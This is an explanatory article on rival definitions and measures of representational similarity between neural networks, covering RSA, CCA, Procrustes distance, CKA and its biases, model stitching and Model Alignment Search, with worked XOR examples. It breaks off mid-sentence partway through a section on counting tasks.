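# Experiments that decide between definitions of "the same internal computation" in neural networks

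## What it means to say that two networks compute the same thing

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly so that the function's outputs on example inputs come closer to the desired ones. Researchers who compare two trained networks, or two parts of one network, often conclude that both compute the same thing internally. This phrase has no agreed exact meaning. Research groups define it differently and measure different quantities, so a pair of networks can count as the same under one definition and different under another.

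### Layers, activations and the representation matrix

A network processes its input in stages called layers, each made up of units, also called neurons. A unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the result. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The function's output is the unit's activation for that input. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

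*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of comparison methods, describes the standard way to record activations for comparing networks. Researchers choose a layer with $D$ units and a set of $N$ inputs, run the network on each input, and write the activations as a matrix $R$ with $N$ rows and $D$ columns. Each row contains the whole layer's response to one input, and each column contains one unit's responses to all the inputs. This matrix is the network's representation of those inputs at that layer. A different layer or set of inputs gives a different matrix, even though the network has not changed.

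For example, a network with two hidden ReLU units can compute XOR in more than one way. XOR is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Network A has the units $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, and its output is their sum. Network B has the units $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, and its output is the first minus twice the second.

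| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The two columns under A form its representation matrix, and the two under B form B's.

### Why two training runs end with different weights

Training usually starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order, both of which depend on the random seed, a number that starts the computer's random-number generator. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how small a difference can make two training runs diverge. They trained a network for a while, copied it, altered one copy slightly, and then trained both copies on the same examples in the same order. Changing a single weight reliably led the copies to different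 final weights if the change was made early in training, but not if it was made later.

Part of the difference between two runs is only a matter of labelling. A network with one hidden layer computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{j} a_j \, \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

where $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the incoming weights and constant of hidden unit $j$, $\sigma$ is the fixed function, and $a_j$ contains the unit's outgoing weights. Swapping two units, along with all their weights, swaps two terms of a sum and leaves the total unchanged. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, study this and other reparameterisations, meaning changes to the weights that leave the function exactly as it was. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orderings, all with the same outputs. In a deeper network each hidden layer has its own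 orderings, as *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) sets out, and a reordering permutes the layer's activations while the final output stays put. Training has no preference among them. A proof in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) establishes that training from reordered starting weights ends at the correspondingly reordered final weights, so the random start settles which unit gets which job.

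So it is generally pointless to compare unit 1 of one network with unit 1 of another. Similarity measures are functions that give a score to a pair of representations, and nearly all the ones Klabunde and colleagues list return the same score whatever the order of the columns. A change that doesn't affect a measure's score, such as this reordering, is called an invariance of that measure.

Relabelling does not explain every difference between trained networks. Theiss and colleagues trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR from random starts and obtained six distinct solutions in two families. The two families computed different functions, and their patterns of similarity among the four inputs were nearly uncorrelated.

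With larger networks, it is harder to tell how much of the difference is relabelling. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained 50 small transformers (the architecture behind most language models) to sort elliptic curves, objects from number theory, into two classes. The runs differed only in their random seeds. Pairs of networks agreed on 99.2% of the test curves on average, and every pair agreed on at least 98.8%. Konda then blended the weights of each pair in varying proportions. The worst blend for each pair averaged about 44% accuracy, no better than guessing. Konda did not reorder the units before blending, so this result shows that the weights are arranged differently, but not whether the networks work differently.

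### Outputs, information and steps

People who say that two networks compute the same thing may mean that the networks give the same outputs, that they hold the same information internally, or that they reach their outputs by the same steps.

For ordinary computer programs, *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) defines functional equivalence as giving the same output for every input. This can be checked by comparing outputs one at a time if there are finitely many inputs, but no general method exists for infinitely many. Neural network researchers normally compare outputs only on a test set, which is a weaker criterion. Networks A and B agree on all four XOR inputs, for example, but A outputs 2 and B outputs 0 on the input (2, 0). Klabunde and colleagues warn that high agreement may only mean that the test inputs were easy, and that unusual inputs tend to reveal differences.

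For language models, even agreement on ordinary text is a matter of degree. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models differing only in seed assign to the next word or word fragment. The larger models drew closer together late in training, while the smallest finished about as far apart as they had begun. The models agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones. The largest had 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the result gives little idea of how closely two current commercial models would agree.

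The information in a network's activations is what one could recover from them. Network A's hidden layer responds identically to (0, 0) and (1, 1), so its activations can't be used to tell those inputs apart. B's hidden layer separates those two inputs but merges (0, 1) with (1, 0). Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make the comparison exact with conditional mutual information. The quantity $I(X; Z_B \mid Z_A)$ is the number of bits about the input $X$ that B's activations $Z_B$ add for someone who already has A's activations $Z_A$. Two representations hold the same information about the input when this quantity is zero in both directions. For A and B, with the four inputs equally likely, it is half a bit each way. For the correct answer $Y$, the corresponding quantity is zero each way, because either hidden layer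 alone determines the answer. A and B therefore hold the same information about the task but different information about the input. Almudévar and Ortega prove that matching information about the input guarantees matching information about every task whose answer the input determines. Matching information about a task does not guarantee matching information about the input, since two networks can discard different details that are irrelevant to the task.

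Almudévar and Ortega use "functional similarity" to mean equal information about a task, whereas Klabunde and colleagues use it to mean similar outputs. A layer can contain the answer without the rest of the network making full use of it, so two networks can be similar in the first sense but not the second.

Two networks can also produce the same outputs by different steps. Network A subtracts each input from the other and adds the results, while network B counts the ones and cancels the count when there are two. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built a larger example, in which the task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They devised six procedures by hand: four sort the list and then check it, and two look for duplicates by counting. They translated each procedure into a transformer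 and generated 100 variants of it, all with at least 96% accuracy. The 600 networks give nearly identical outputs, but those built from different procedures use different steps. These steps are known because they were built in, whereas the steps of a network that learned from data are not known in advance.

Two networks can have the same outputs and still differ internally in ways that matter. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two small networks that turn a pixel's coordinates into its colour. Both draw the same picture of a skull, and since the picture shows the output for every pixel, the match covers their whole behaviour. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search, the other from conventional training on the finished image. Each hidden unit's activations also form a picture, and these pictures showed orderly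 parts in the evolved network and a jumble in the trained one. Adjusting weights varied the image in meaningful ways far more readily in the evolved network, a practical difference that comparing outputs could not have revealed. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise in this position paper that large models have the same disorder, but the skull example does not settle whether they do.

### From an informal idea to a measured number

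Turning the idea that two networks are alike into a number in a published table takes several decisions. Suppose someone says that two rooms are equally warm. The informal idea is that a person would be as comfortable in one as in the other. A candidate definition makes this idea exact, for example by requiring the two rooms to have the same air temperature at every point at all times. Applying the definition requires choosing where and when to measure and how large a difference to tolerate, for example at table height, at noon, and within half a degree. The definition with these choices fixed is an operationalisation. If no thermometer is available, one might read the thermostats on the walls instead. The thermostat reading is then a proxy, a quantity used in place of the one of interest because it is easier to get.

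Any of these links can fail while the others hold. A thermostat beside a draughty door gives a low reading even when the air at the table is fine. Two rooms may have the same temperature at noon but not at midnight. Two rooms may also have the same air temperature everywhere and at all times, yet one feels colder because its walls are cold. A better thermometer would not help in that last case, because the measurements are right and the fault is in the definition.

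Almudévar and Ortega start from the informal idea that two layers hold equivalent information, and they define this equivalence by the zero-bit condition above. They point out that mutual information is hard to estimate and that the definition assumes translations between the layers can be arbitrarily complex. So they restrict the translations to a chosen family, such as linear maps. In practice, they translate one network's activations with the best map in the family, feed the result into the later layers of the other network, and divide the resulting accuracy by the second network's own accuracy. They do this in both directions and take the lower result as the score.

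Networks A and B get a perfect 1 on this score with linear maps. The map from A to B replaces B's first unit with the sum of A's units and B's second unit with zero. B's output stage then gives the right answer every time, and a similar map works in reverse. The perfect score is therefore not evidence that the two layers hold the same information about the input. Two layers with identical information can also score low, if no map in the chosen family can translate between them. Accuracy is also a coarse proxy because it depends only on the top answer, so a loss of confidence that leaves that answer in place doesn't affect it.

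### Yes-or-no sameness and graded scores

In ordinary speech, "the same" behaves like an equivalence relation. Everything is the same as itself; if P is the same as Q, then Q is the same as P; and if P is the same as Q and Q is the same as S, then P is the same as S, a property called transitivity. Klabunde and colleagues define equivalence of representations so that it has all three properties. They fix a group of permitted transformations, such as all reorderings of the columns, and call two representations equivalent if some permitted transformation turns one into the other. Doing two permitted transformations in a row is also permitted, so equivalence is transitive.

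Separately trained networks almost never match exactly, so researchers report a graded score and often treat pairs above some threshold as the same. Sameness defined this way is not transitive. Suppose we record one unit from each of three networks on two inputs and get the activations (1, 0), (0.91, 0.42) and (0.64, 0.77). We score each pair of networks by the cosine of the angle between their activation vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The first and second networks score 0.908, the second and third score 0.903, and the first and third score 0.64. With a threshold of 0.9, the first network counts as the same as the second, and the second as the same as the third, but the first does not count as the same as the third. In a chain of five networks whose vectors each turn 22.5 degrees further in the same direction, neighbors score 0.92 but the first and last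 networks score 0.

A measure that is a true distance at least limits the drift, because two steps of at most $\varepsilon$ each leave the endpoints within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. The angle is such a distance, but several popular scores are not in their usual form, according to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues. In either case, finding that a small model matches a medium one and the medium one matches a large one does not show that the small and large models match, so one has to compare those two directly.

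### Reusing an explanation on another network

Whether two networks compute the same thing matters in practice because an explanation of one might be reused for the other. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a network's procedure from its internal parts, takes a lot of labour and computing, especially for large models. Sun and Toneva propose interpreting a small model and applying the result to a large one that shares its procedure. They tested this on sentences in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, where the model should supply "Mary". Earlier analyses had found one mechanism in two GPT-2 models and another in the Pythia family of open models. Sun and Toneva's similarity score averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. They conclude that, on this task, an analysis of Pythia-160M also applies to Pythia-2.8b, which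 is more than fifteen times the size. The method reproduced a known answer, which is encouraging, but it relied on knowing which components of each model take part in the task, so it has not yet removed the need to analyse the large model.

How much of two networks has to match depends on what the explanation claims. Konda traced individual units in only one of the 50 elliptic-curve networks, the one whose outputs were most typical. Konda also checked a coarser finding, that the networks attend mainly to the prime-numbered positions in their input, and it held in all 50. Agreement on 99.2% of outputs would not by itself have justified extending either finding from one network to the others.

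Researchers have developed three main views of what must match, and they disagree about whether any one of them can serve every purpose. On the first view, two networks compute the same thing if the same inputs produce the same arrangement of activations in both. On the second, they do if one network's activations can replace the other's with the same effect on behaviour. On the third, they do if both carry out the same algorithm, so that intervening on a step in either network has the effect the algorithm predicts.

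## First view: the same arrangement of activations

The philosopher Paul Churchland held that two inputs are similar in meaning to a network when they produce nearby patterns of activation. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that this gives no way to compare two minds. A position in a space has meaning only relative to the space's dimensions, and two networks with different weights or numbers of units have different dimensions. We could not tell whether those dimensions correspond without already knowing when activation patterns in two networks have the same meaning.

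Laakso and Cottrell (1998) replied in *How Can I Know What You Think?* that the dimensions do not have to correspond. On their account, what a layer represents lies in which inputs it places close together and which far apart, so two networks represent their inputs alike when these distances match. The number of units does not matter, because the distance between the activations for two inputs is a single number in a layer of any width.

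Their procedure is to run both networks on the same $N$ inputs, compute the Euclidean distance between every pair of rows in each representation, and correlate the two lists of $N(N-1)/2$ distances. For the XOR networks A and B from the previous section, each list has six entries.

| Pair of inputs | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
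| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0 | 2.24 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 1.41 | 0 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |

The correlation is −0.89. The two networks give the same output on all four inputs, but on this view they are close to opposites.

Laakso and Cottrell tried the procedure on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They presented the samples in different codes, such as decimal fractions or binary digits, and treated each code as a different sense organ. Networks with three hidden units correlated above 0.87 with others trained on the same code, and above 0.8 across three of the four codes. The inputs in those three codes already correlated with one another at about 0.6 or more. In a second experiment, networks with 3 to 10 hidden units correlated with one another at 0.93 on average, but with their own inputs at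 only 0.23, so their shared arrangement did not simply come from the data.

The second experiment produced a less favourable result. Networks trained on light measurements correlated at only about 0.3 with networks trained on a code that numbered the samples in order, although both had learned the same five labels. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the likely reason. The high correlations may also be due in large part to the labels, since any two layers that gather each colour into a tight cluster will have similar lists of distances. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* argues that these simulations cannot answer a further part of Fodor and Lepore's attack, which is based on differences between individuals' histories.

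### Four similarity measures

Neuroscientists arrived at the same idea while testing models of the brain against recordings. They had to decide which unit of the model corresponds to which recorded cell or voxel (a small block of tissue in a brain scan). In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed instead comparing the pattern of dissimilarities between responses to different stimuli. In *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) argue that a good description of a brain region should be robust to differences between individual brains that don't affect the computation. The dissimilarities leave out the roles of individual neurons but still record which stimuli the region can tell apart.

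Let $R$ and $R'$ be two representations of the same $N$ inputs, with $D$ and $D'$ units and $D \le D'$. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes a dissimilarity $d$ between every pair of rows in each matrix and correlates the results:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(R,R') = \operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\big(d(R_i,R_j),\; d(R'_i,R'_j)\big).$$

With Euclidean distance as $d$, this is Laakso and Cottrell's procedure. Many neuroscientists use one minus the correlation between the two rows instead.

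Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the units in $R$ and a weighted sum of the units in $R'$ that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then looks for another such pair, uncorrelated with the sums already found, and so on up to $D$ pairs:

$$\rho_i = \max_{w_i,\,w'_i} \operatorname{corr}(R w_i,\; R' w'_i), \qquad \mathrm{CCA}(R,R') = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \rho_i^2.$$

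Some researchers average the $\rho_i$ without squaring them.

Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating and reflecting one representation to fit the other as closely as possible:

$$\mathrm{Proc}(R,R') = \min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert RQ - R' \rVert_F .$$

Here $Q$ is an alignment map that can only rotate or reflect, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This formula works only for layers of equal width, but Klabunde and colleagues give an equivalent one for unequal widths.

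Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing networks. After subtracting from each column its mean,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(R,R') = \frac{\lVert R'^\top R \rVert_F^2}{\lVert R^\top R \rVert_F \,\lVert R'^\top R' \rVert_F}.$$

The numerator of CKA equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of their dot product in one network times their dot product in the other. So although the numerator appears to compare units with units, CKA too compares arrangements of inputs, using dot products instead of distances. It ranges from 0 to 1.

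The measures differ in their invariances.

| Change to one representation | RSA (Euclidean) | CCA | Procrustes | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the units | same score | same score | same score | same score |
| Rotation or reflection | same score | same score | same score | same score |
| Multiplying everything by one positive number | same score | same score | changes | same score |
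| Adding a constant to each unit | same score | same score | changes | same score |
| Any invertible linear map | changes | same score | changes | changes |

A measure's invariances can depend on how it is computed. Centring both matrices and scaling them to the same overall size makes Procrustes invariant to added constants and overall scaling, but still not to every invertible linear map. Researchers often report this version as an angle. RSA loses its invariance to rotation when it uses correlations between rows.

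### Choosing a measure is choosing what to ignore

Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent quantities that vary across the inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. One network has the hidden layer $(x_1, x_2)$ and another has $(x_1, 3x_2)$. For CCA the two are identical, because dividing the second unit by three recovers the original and both canonical correlations equal 1. For CKA, dividing each matrix product by the number of inputs gives

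$$\frac{R^\top R}{N} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{R'^\top R'}{N} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&9\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{R'^\top R}{N} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix},$$

and so

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1^2+3^2}{\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{1^2+9^2}} = \frac{10}{\sqrt2\,\sqrt{82}} \approx 0.78 .$$

The table applies the same arithmetic to a few other pairs and shows how much the measures can differ. Here $z$ is noise with variance 1, unrelated to $x_1$ and $x_2$. The last column is the cosine of the Procrustes angle, so 1 means a perfect match in every column.

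| One layer | Other layer | CCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1, x_2)$ | $(x_1, 3x_2)$ | 1 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| $(3x_1, x_2)$ | $(x_1, 3x_2)$ | 1 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| $(x_1, 3x_2)$ | $(z, 3x_2)$ | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| XOR network A | XOR network B | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

The layers $(3x_1, x_2)$ and $(x_1, 3x_2)$ contain the same information, but their CKA is only 0.22. The layer $(z, 3x_2)$ has lost $x_1$, yet its CKA with $(x_1, 3x_2)$ is 0.99. CCA ranks the two pairs in the opposite order. The rankings differ because CKA depends almost entirely on how strongly a layer expresses each quantity, which CCA ignores.

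One reason to ignore the tripling of $x_2$ is that the next layer of a network can cancel it by dividing the corresponding weights by three. Kornblith and colleagues argue that scale matters because gradient descent, the usual training method, learns first along the directions in which the data vary most, and because networks trained from different random starts end up with similar directions of largest variance. A measure with CCA's invariances also gives the same score to every representation that has as many independent units as there are inputs. The XOR networks are close to this case. With only four inputs, any two layers with two independent units each must share at least one perfect correlation, so the networks' CCA score of 0.5 is the lowest possible.

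Even rotation can destroy meaning. Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations in which each axis runs between opposites such as "bright" and "dark", and a rotation would destroy what each axis means. Mutual information, the number of bits that two representations share, is at the other extreme. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) points out that it stays the same under any relabelling of activations that loses no information, however irregular, whereas linear CKA can drop sharply. Kornblith and colleagues consider mutual information too permissive for comparing layers, because in a network whose every layer can be inverted, any two layers share all the information about the input and every pair gets the same score.

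The choice of measure can change the conclusion, as a recent dispute over large models shows. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, holds that increasingly capable networks converge on a common representation, even when some learn from images and others from text. Their evidence was that more capable networks agree more about which inputs are each input's nearest neighbours. Later studies used other measures and reached different conclusions. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks the criteria by strength. Agreement on all distances implies agreement on distances up to a common scale, which is enough to fix linear CKA. Agreement up to scale implies agreement on the order of the distances, and hence on the nearest neighbours. None of the converses holds. For example, stretching all distances unevenly while keeping their order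 leaves every input's nearest neighbours unchanged but can lower CKA. The evidence for the hypothesis therefore used one of the weakest criteria, although the hypothesis in its ideal form concerns the strongest.

Shi and colleagues also found that how a measure is applied can matter as much as which measure is used. One of the studies had corrected each score for the value expected by chance, and the growth of CKA with model size largely disappeared. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, this correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues attribute the reversal to taking the highest score over all pairs of layers before correcting. When the layer was fixed in advance, at mid-depth or at the end, the correction did not change the trend's sign. They therefore consider it an open question whether the overall arrangement converges.

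### The case for comparing arrangements

This view requires only two sets of recordings on the same inputs. Experimenters don't need access to the weights, the ability to alter an activation and watch the output, or a prior theory of what the units do. They can therefore use it on brains, where they can seldom replace one pattern of activity with another, and on a layer whose activations were recorded but whose network is unavailable. They can also compare layers of any two widths, or a network with a brain region.

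CKA's best-known success is a test in which the right answer is hardly in doubt. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starts. For each layer of one network, they picked the most similar layer of another and checked whether it was at the same depth. Linear CKA picked correctly 99.3% of the time and a linear regression score 45.4%. CCA picked correctly 10.6% of the time when its correlations were squared before averaging, and 1.4% when they were not. Guessing would succeed about one time in ten. CKA did not have this advantage in transformers, where all the layers have equal width. Every measure did reasonably well there, and CCA with squaring was among the slightly better ones. The test only shows that a measure can recognise corresponding layers, which is weak evidence that it can tell whether two layers compute the same thing.

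Other evidence has also confirmed some findings from CKA. When Kornblith and colleagues made a network eight times deeper by repeating its layers, CKA showed that more than half of the layers had representations very similar to the last layer's. Simple classifiers trained on each layer stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which confirmed that the later layers added nothing useful. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) still uses linear CKA in this way. It reports high similarity among late layers and takes this as evidence that they refine the features little, but warns that a high score does not mean one layer is a literal copy of another.

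### How reliable is CKA?

The simplest problem comes from having too few inputs. In the ordinary version of CKA, each input's dot product with itself counts along with all the others. In a very wide layer, unrelated random activations are nearly at right angles, so these self-products dominate and every representation begins to look like every other. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite an approximation for random data, which for two layers of equal width $P$ reduces to

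$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{P}{P+N+1}.$$

On 1,024 inputs, two unrelated random layers should score about 0.5 if each has 1,024 units, and above 0.99 if each has 250,000.

Brain recordings often have many measurements and few stimuli. Murphy and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks with brain responses to the same pictures, then shuffled the brain data so that responses were no longer matched to the right pictures. For magnetoencephalography recordings, ordinary CKA was as high after shuffling as before. For functional magnetic resonance imaging, it was only slightly lower after shuffling.

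Kornblith and colleagues updated their paper to add a debiased version of CKA, which removes the effect of the self-products. In Murphy and colleagues' experiment, it gave zero for shuffled and random data, a small positive score for the magnetic resonance recordings, and zero for the magnetoencephalography recordings. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses a similar correction to compute CKA in small batches, which avoids holding the activations for an entire dataset in memory.

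For ordinary networks, where inputs are easy to obtain, researchers can also use more of them. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA scores stabilized at about 10,000 images, while a variant that gives most weight to close neighbours needed 30,000. Published scores may still not be comparable, because *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) found that different variants of CKA give different values on the same data.

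CKA depends mainly on the directions of largest variance (the largest principal components), and using more inputs does not change this. Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA is, in effect, CCA with each direction weighted by the variance it carries. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) finds that scrambling one component lowers CKA roughly in proportion to the square of that component's variance. This is why replacing $x_1$ with noise in the table above lowered CKA by only 1 part in 82. The paper also finds that a related measure, normalised Bures similarity, depends on the variance itself rather than its square. This measure equals the Procrustes cosine, which fell to 0.90 for the same pair.

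CKA can miss the loss of a small component that the network needs. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding by Ding and colleagues that removing low-variance components barely changes CKA, even when a classifier trained on the layer becomes much less accurate. CKA can also be low for two representations that are identical except that one contains strong irrelevant noise spread over many dimensions. For this case, *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a score at most of the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions in the shared part and $P$ is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, this is about 0.1.

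The defence of CKA is that it deliberately gives the largest components the most weight. Kornblith and colleagues found that the similarities between their networks lay mainly in those components. In the last layer before the output stage, the shared part had about ten dimensions, and the task had ten classes. This supports using CKA to find what independently trained networks have in common, but it is weak support for using CKA to show that nothing important differs. Kornblith and colleagues leave open whether other weightings would suit other purposes.

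Davari and colleagues press a deeper objection. They take a representation, leave a share $s$ of its rows where they are, and shift all the others by the same distance $c$ in the same direction. As $c$ grows, the linear CKA between the original and the altered copy approaches

$$\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\lVert \text{mean of the unmoved rows}\rVert^2}{\text{mean squared length of all rows}}\cdot\sqrt{d},$$

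where $d$ is the effective number of dimensions over which the original rows spread. The formula also covers a single outlier, since moving one point away from the rest changes the arrangement in the same way as moving the rest away from it. With 10,000 inputs, an effective dimension of 100 and an outlier that began at a typical distance from the centre, the limit is about 0.001, although 9,999 points have kept their positions.

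Such a shift need not affect the network's behaviour, because the next layer's output doesn't change if its weights are at right angles to the direction of the shift. Davari and colleagues prove that one can also move two classes apart so that CKA falls to the same limit, while the same flat boundary still separates them with the same margin. They also raise and lower CKA by optimising networks directly, without substantially changing what the networks do.

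Someone who holds the first view can answer that these examples change the arrangement, sometimes drastically, so a measure of arrangement should change too. That is fair, but a single outlier hardly alters how the other 9,999 inputs lie relative to one another. Outliers also affect results in real networks. Davari and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and colleagues that traced a widely discussed pattern of high CKA among the late layers of large networks to a few dominant inputs. It is therefore sensible to check whether a score holds after such inputs are removed.

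Linear CKA looks less flawed when the changes to a network are less contrived. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) compares returning a layer of a trained network to its weights from before training with giving it new random ones. Linear CKA could distinguish the two, but it predicted the resulting test accuracy less well than two other measures computed from data. RSA is open to a similar criticism. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that mistaken conclusions about mechanism drawn from RSA scores could explain contradictory findings about primate vision and deep networks.

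One could try to repair CKA by first removing every difference that doesn't affect the network's function. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows how badly uncorrected CKA can fail, using a family of examples where it equals $2M/(M^2+1)$, which tends to 0 as $M$ grows. The paper defines a canonical CKA that discounts rescaled, duplicated and redundant units, and proves that it equals 1 under the theory's conditions for alignment. But identifying a redundant unit requires knowing what later layers do with it, and recorded activations alone don't contain that information.

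## Second view: the same effect on behaviour

A layer's recorded activations show how it arranges its inputs, but not how later layers use that arrangement. The second view counts two internal states as the same if they have the same effect on the network's output, however different their activations look.

This view has two forms. In one, parts of two networks are the same if either part's activations can replace the other's without changing the behaviour. In the other, two networks are the same if they compute the same function on every possible input, including inputs that no dataset contains.

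The two forms can give different results. On the four XOR inputs, the hidden layers of the XOR networks A and B are interchangeable under linear maps, but the networks compute different functions because their outputs differ on (2, 0).

### Stitching one network to another

The usual test of interchangeability is stitching. The experimenter picks a layer in a source network and a layer in a target network, runs the source on an input, translates its activations with an alignment map, and feeds the result into the target's later layers. Both networks keep their weights. Only the map $M$ is trained, to minimise

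$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell\big(g(M\,h(x_n)),\; y_n\big),$$

where $h(x_n)$ is the source's activations for input $x_n$, $g$ is the target's later layers, $y_n$ is the desired output, and $\ell$ is a penalty for missing it. The score is the accuracy of the combined network on new inputs. Nothing in the formula rewards $M$ for reproducing the target's own activations. Any translation that leads to the right output will do.

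A successful stitch in one direction does not guarantee success in the other. Suppose two deeper networks both compute $|x_1 - x_2|$ on every input, as network A does. The early network finishes the calculation before the layer where the experimenter makes the swap, so that layer holds only the answer $y$. The late network passes $x_1$ and $x_2$ through that layer unchanged and does the calculation afterwards. Stitching from the early network to the late one works on every input, because a linear map can turn $y$ into the pair $(y, 0)$, and the late network then computes $|y - 0| = y$. Stitching in the opposite direction fails, because no linear map can turn $x_1$ and $x_2$ into their absolute difference. On the XOR inputs, a linear map gets at most three of the four answers right after rounding.

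### Model Alignment Search

*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) changes stitching by replacing only part of the target's activations and requiring the swap to work in every direction. The method builds on distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) developed in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* to match parts of a network to the variables of an algorithm. Grant replaces the algorithm with a second network.

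A quantity such as a running count is usually spread across many units and mixed with other information. Rotating the activations can gather it into a few coordinates, and an experimenter can then swap those coordinates and leave the rest unchanged.

1. Run the source network on one input and the target network on another, and record the activations $h_S$ and $h_T$ at the chosen layer.
2. Multiply each by its own network's matrix, $R_S$ or $R_T$. Each matrix is a rotation times one overall scale factor.
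3. Replace some coordinates of the rotated target activations with the same coordinates of the rotated source activations.
4. Undo the target's rotation and let the target network carry on from the result.
5. Compare what it does with what it should do if the transfer has succeeded.

For two layers of equal width, steps 2 to 4 give the target the new activations

$$v = R_T^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,R_T h_T + D\,R_S h_S\big].$$

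The mask $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every coordinate to replace and a 0 for every coordinate to keep. The experimenter either fixes the number of replaced coordinates in advance or lets training determine it.

Training adjusts only the two matrices. Either network can be the source or the target, which gives four pairings, including transfers from each network to itself, and the same two matrices are used for all four. The score is the share of new trials in which the target behaves as expected. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) calls this share interchange intervention accuracy, because an interchange intervention replaces activations from one input with activations from another.

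The experimenter also chooses what to transfer. For the target to do whatever the source would have done, the swap must carry everything relevant to the output. If the swap is meant to change only the count, the target should behave as it would with the new count and everything else unchanged.

### What transferred in the counting tasks

Grant trained small networks to count. Each sequence shows 1 to 20 items and then a trigger, after which the network has to produce one response per item, then an end marker. The multi-object task has three kinds of item and a separate response symbol, while the same-object task uses a single symbol for items and responses. Every network reached more than 99.99% accuracy before Grant compared them, so their outputs hardly differed within a task.

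Suppose the target network has two responses left to give and the source network has five. If the count transfers successfully, the target should give five more responses and then stop. Grant scored a trial as correct only if the network got every predictable symbol correct after the swap.

The results for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a state forward, depended on what Grant transferred. Swapping everything relevant to the output worked between networks that differed only in their random seeds. Swapping only the count worked between gated recurrent units, a type of recurrent network, when both had learned the multi-object task, but failed when either had learned the same-object task. Ordinary linear maps trained and scored in one direction did transfer the count between same-object networks, so the two methods give different results for the same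 networks.

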